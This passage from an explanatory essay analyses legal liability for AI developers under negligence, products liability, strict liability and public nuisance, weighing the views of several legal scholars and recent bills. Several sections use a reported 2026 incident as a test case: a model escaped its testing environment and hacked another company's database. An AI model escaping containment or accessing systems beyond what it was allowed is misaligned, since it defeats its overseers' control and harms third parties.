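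### Can custom guide a jury?

Industry custom offers little guidance if developers never agree on good practice. Choi points out that years of attempts to define reasonable software development have failed, and that AI developers may split into similar factions. But Choi also sees reason for optimism, because commercial AI systems use fairly similar methods and the community that builds them is small. A plaintiff needs developers to agree only on the precaution in dispute. For example, developers could all protect model weights from theft even if they disagree about how to test models.

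Fathom, an AI policy organisation, worries that because of the delay before trial, a juror may have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and unsettled. Published standards can help if they are dated, because they record what developers knew and expected at the time.

A harder problem arises when a company runs all the usual tests but its model causes a harm none of them would have caught. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence law has "no purchase" if current science could not have predicted or prevented the behaviour. A court could not name any reasonable precaution the developer had failed to take.

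Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and thinks this defence would invite punitive damages.

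That reply is convincing when the developer knew that serious risks remained. It is weaker when the harm was a complete surprise and other careful companies had released similar models. The plaintiff would then have to argue that the whole industry was careless, without pointing to a neglected precaution like the tugs' radios.

Liability may also discourage developers from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan explains that a company's test results can give plaintiffs evidence of what caused the harm, and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the danger. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive not to test, but it may be stronger for AI developers because they have had no comparable regulator to make them test their products.

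Custom reduces this problem for tests that are already common. If four out of five developers run the hospital simulation, the fifth can't protect itself by not looking, because skipping the test is evidence against it. But custom doesn't help with a danger nobody has investigated yet. The first company to look for it creates a record that plaintiffs could use, while its rivals can still argue that testing for it isn't customary.

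Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harms they cause. After a catastrophe, legislatures could also penalise a developer for omitting a specific precaution that at least one comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. The developer's directors and officers might have to pay as well. This would give companies a reason to copy a good precaution long before it became customary. But Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties alone would overcome the incentive not to look for risks, so he also wants regulation.

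## Stricter liability, legislation and the response to the report

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that the developer was careless. The RAND report examines three other grounds for suing: products liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and public nuisance. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

An incident in July 2026 is a good test of these rules. An OpenAI model escaped a contained testing environment and hacked into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Ramakrishnan describes it as the first known case of a misaligned model getting out of a leading AI company and causing trouble elsewhere. Hugging Face hadn't bought the model, and no criminal had misused it.

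### Products liability

According to LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of defective products. The defect can be in the design, the manufacturing or the accompanying information. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, like a cracked bottle in a sound batch. Such defects matter little for AI because every copy of a model has the same weights, so most claims would be about design.

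The plaintiff first has to show that a model is a product, and courts disagree about whether software qualifies. A Missouri appeal court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, while a California court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not. In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product.

One of the two main tests courts use for a defective design is the risk-utility test, in which jurors weigh the design's dangers against its benefits. California's standard jury instruction requires the plaintiff to prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The company must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, and jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

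This is close to the Hand formula with the burden of proof reversed. In the earlier example, nobody could measure how much the $2 million filter reduced the risk. Under California's instruction, that uncertainty hurts the developer rather than the victims, as it would in a negligence suit. Many other states require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was available, which removes much of the victims' advantage.

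Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A developer can fail this test no matter how careful it was. The test suits cases where a chatbot encourages a user's suicide, but it fits large-scale harm poorly because most of the victims may never have used the model. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a company over the fertiliser in the bomb. They lost in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court could reason the same way about a model that helped a terrorist.

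In many states an obvious malfunction can also be evidence of a defect. A malfunction usually means a departure from what the manufacturer plainly intended. In The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Mark Geistfeld argues that this definition fits AI poorly. An airbag has precise physical triggers, so an engineer can check whether it opened when it should have. Developers train an AI model instead of specifying each response, so there may be no exact specification to compare its behaviour with.

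A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Courts often presume that the user would have followed a proper warning, which makes causation easier to prove. But a warning wouldn't deter a terrorist or reach patients whose hospital had never dealt with the developer.

The biggest limitation of products liability is that it covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. OpenAI was running its model internally, so Hugging Face would have no products liability claim. Ramakrishnan points out that the doctrine also excludes stolen weights and probably models that a developer publishes without a commercial motive.

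Catherine Sharkey, a law professor, is the best-known advocate of products liability for AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she takes the regulation of medical products as a model because lawsuits and federal regulation of those products inform each other. An article in Lawfare adds that focusing on defects spares courts from examining developers' practices, which are often opaque.

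Ramakrishnan replies that those practices are often what went wrong. For example, an automatic system might flag a user who is planning a cyberattack, and the employee who should review the alert might ignore it. The model may have no design defect, and a jury instruction about "alternative design" would only confuse matters. Sharkey correctly argues that a design claim can cover choices about testing and training data, but it is hard to see how it would cover the employee's mistake.

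The disagreement has narrowed. Ramakrishnan is open to products liability as a supplement to negligence, and Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) recommends different rules, including negligence, for different kinds of AI harm.

### Abnormally dangerous activities and public nuisance

Blasting with dynamite can throw debris somewhere unexpected even if the crew does everything right. The law treats it as abnormally dangerous, so anyone the debris injures can recover damages without proving carelessness, though they still have to prove that the blasting caused the injury. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, reaches a similar conclusion from developers' admissions that they don't know what their technology can do.

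Existing law makes this difficult. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a handgun, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than the result of misuse. An activity in common use is also less likely to qualify, and under one influential formulation it can't qualify at all. Ramakrishnan expects this obstacle to grow as more companies build powerful models.

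Hugging Face could overcome the first obstacle because OpenAI was running the model itself. But the doctrine covers risks that remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. If ordinary precautions would have contained the model, OpenAI could argue that its testing wasn't abnormally dangerous, although that argument would help Hugging Face prove negligence.

The RAND report has a short chapter on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as public health. A state or city can sue over widespread damage without proving each resident's injury, and can ask for the cost of repairing it. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends to businesses that sell lawful products. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson because it held that public nuisance didn't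 cover the sale of lawful products. A worm that closed a city's hospitals might still count as a public nuisance, but a break-in at one company's database probably wouldn't.

### Should strict liability replace negligence?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developers of the most advanced AI should be strictly liable for the harm they cause, as people who use explosives are. Part of the argument is that negligence law does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. A truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier puts pedestrians at risk with each extra mile, but hardly any court would call that choice negligent if the driver drove carefully. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident and so would have a reason to take the shorter route. Weil thinks negligence law has the same gap when a company decides to build or release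 a dangerous model. As the previous section explained, Ramakrishnan answers that the release can itself be negligent.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming very well, and one of its many students uses the lessons to rob a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, and it might respond by making the model refuse to teach programming to anyone.

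Weil proposes that the government subsidise beneficial AI development through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work. A grant to the company wouldn't stop it from blocking the lessons, because each lesson would still add to its liability. The government would have to reward particular answers to particular kinds of question, which is hardly practical.

A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but it would be hard to decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid without human help seems to, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software helps defenders as well as attackers. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could separate such cases only by weighing risks against benefits, which negligence already requires.

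The objection about lost benefits is convincing for widely used models but weaker for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI could expect to profit from its internal research, and making it pay damages for an escape wouldn't give it a reason to refuse customers' questions.

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages more widely, to cover disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose an AI agent does $2 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same weakness carried a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. A developer worth $1 billion could not pay the other $9 billion. An extra award of $90 million, 1% of that $9 billion, would make the developer pay for the risk before any such disaster happened.

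This is a clever way to use a small accident to prevent a large one, but it has two serious problems. Jurors would have to estimate the 1%, and the award would be 45 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio satisfy the Constitution.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan accepts that some victims shouldn't need detailed evidence of what went wrong inside a company. The 2026 article proposes a malfunction rule within negligence. If a model plainly misbehaves, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find from that alone that the developer breached its duty. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

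The rule builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that doesn't normally happen without it. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could define a malfunction by looking at whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. The court could also compare the behaviour with what the developer wanted the model to do.

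A drawback of stricter liability is that plaintiffs might stop looking for evidence of how a company made its decisions, which teaches the public a lot. Ramakrishnan considers it unfair to put the burden of providing that public benefit on victims with strong claims. Plaintiffs would also still have a reason to investigate, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. The suit over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, already alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

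Hugging Face would benefit from this rule, since hacking is a crime when a person does it. It would still have to show a kind of loss that negligence law covers. Ramakrishnan discusses a hypothetical model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything. The company spends heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself, but tort law currently offers no remedy for those expenses. A court would have to create a new duty, perhaps borrowing from the federal statute against computer hacking. If most of Hugging Face's losses were of this kind, proving a breach of duty would not be enough to win.

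### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey give several reasons why legislators might want to add to tort law. Uncertainty about liability could make some developers too cautious and lead others to ignore the danger of being sued. Some developers may discount serious risks because of unusual views they hold, and the threat of a lawsuit won't worry a company that is sure nothing will go wrong. A company also can't lose more than its total assets, however much harm it does.

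The $2 million filter cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A developer worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so the filter reduces its expected loss by only 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million. A company that cared only about its own money would therefore leave the filter out.

Strict liability doesn't fix this, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives. Suppose the filter lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected loss falls from $10 million to $9 million. Under negligence, a developer that installs the filter might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care and owe nothing, so the filter could save it up to $10 million, which easily justifies the cost.

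But this depends on how courts treat causation. On these figures, a developer without the filter could contest factual cause. If that defence worked, the developer would have no financial reason to install the filter.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to be more generous to plaintiffs than that. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Not all courts go this far, so the developer's incentive to install the filter depends on how likely it thinks it is to face a judge who does.

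A pending claim can also make a company more reckless. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little to lose, so it may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries about this because developers are already racing each other. Neither negligence nor strict liability removes the problem completely, which strengthens the case for safety rules that apply before harm occurs. The RAND report suggests that legislators could set minimum requirements for especially risky kinds of AI development.

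### Less liability in exchange for oversight

Dean Ball, a policy writer, would instead limit developers' liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball observes that American attempts to make software developers liable by statute have mostly failed, but that no general law protects software from tort claims either. Ball's 2025 framework for private governance would let developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would receive protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models.

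This would give developers the certainty that the RAND report found lacking, but victims would bear the losses. If a criminal customer used a certified developer's AI to shut down a hospital, the injured patients could sue the customer, who probably couldn't pay. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares this kind of immunity with ordinary liability and with no-fault compensation, which pays victims without a finding of blame. A compensation fund could pay the hospital patients what the customer couldn't. Safe harbours are also among the six tools that participants proposed alongside the courts in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

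Ramakrishnan would keep tort law as a backstop even after serious regulation is in place, because much of the expertise is inside the companies and regulators may be weak or captured by the industry. The same worry applies to Ball's private certifiers. Ball and Ramakrishnan still agree on a good deal, and in a 2025 paper they wrote together, they argued that one of the main tasks of regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

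### Legislation since 2024

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The legislature still stated in the findings of its 2025 transparency law that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

Another California law from 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. If Hugging Face sued under California law, OpenAI couldn't use the model's independence as a defense. The RAND report recommended this kind of clarification, but the law settles only the question of autonomy.

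Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on products liability. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, includes a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Neither approach clearly fits the case of Hugging Face, which was not a buyer or user of the model that attacked it.

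According to Ramakrishnan, legislators have mostly had chatbot suicides and similar harms in mind. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, is closer to the RAND report's subject. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill is a template for legislators and has no legal force by itself.

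A later RAND study gives reasons to doubt that Congress will act soon. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts over three rounds about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts weren't very optimistic about most of them, and thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They saw the most promise in voluntary safety standards and in incentives to find and disclose risks. They considered mandatory audits and standards among the least promising.

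These results support the RAND report's advice that careful developers should publicise their methods and turn them into industry standards, but are less encouraging about its suggestion of minimum safety requirements. The panel was small, however, and answered in January and February 2025, long before the Hugging Face incident.

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better foundation. He has since moved towards regulation, and the 2026 article calls it urgent because dangerous capabilities are now emerging. For example, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

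The RAND report has attracted little public discussion. Library catalogues list it and a legal blog reproduced its summary, but there is no known published review. Ball's framework cites it, but there is no evidence that it influenced the bills in California or Congress.
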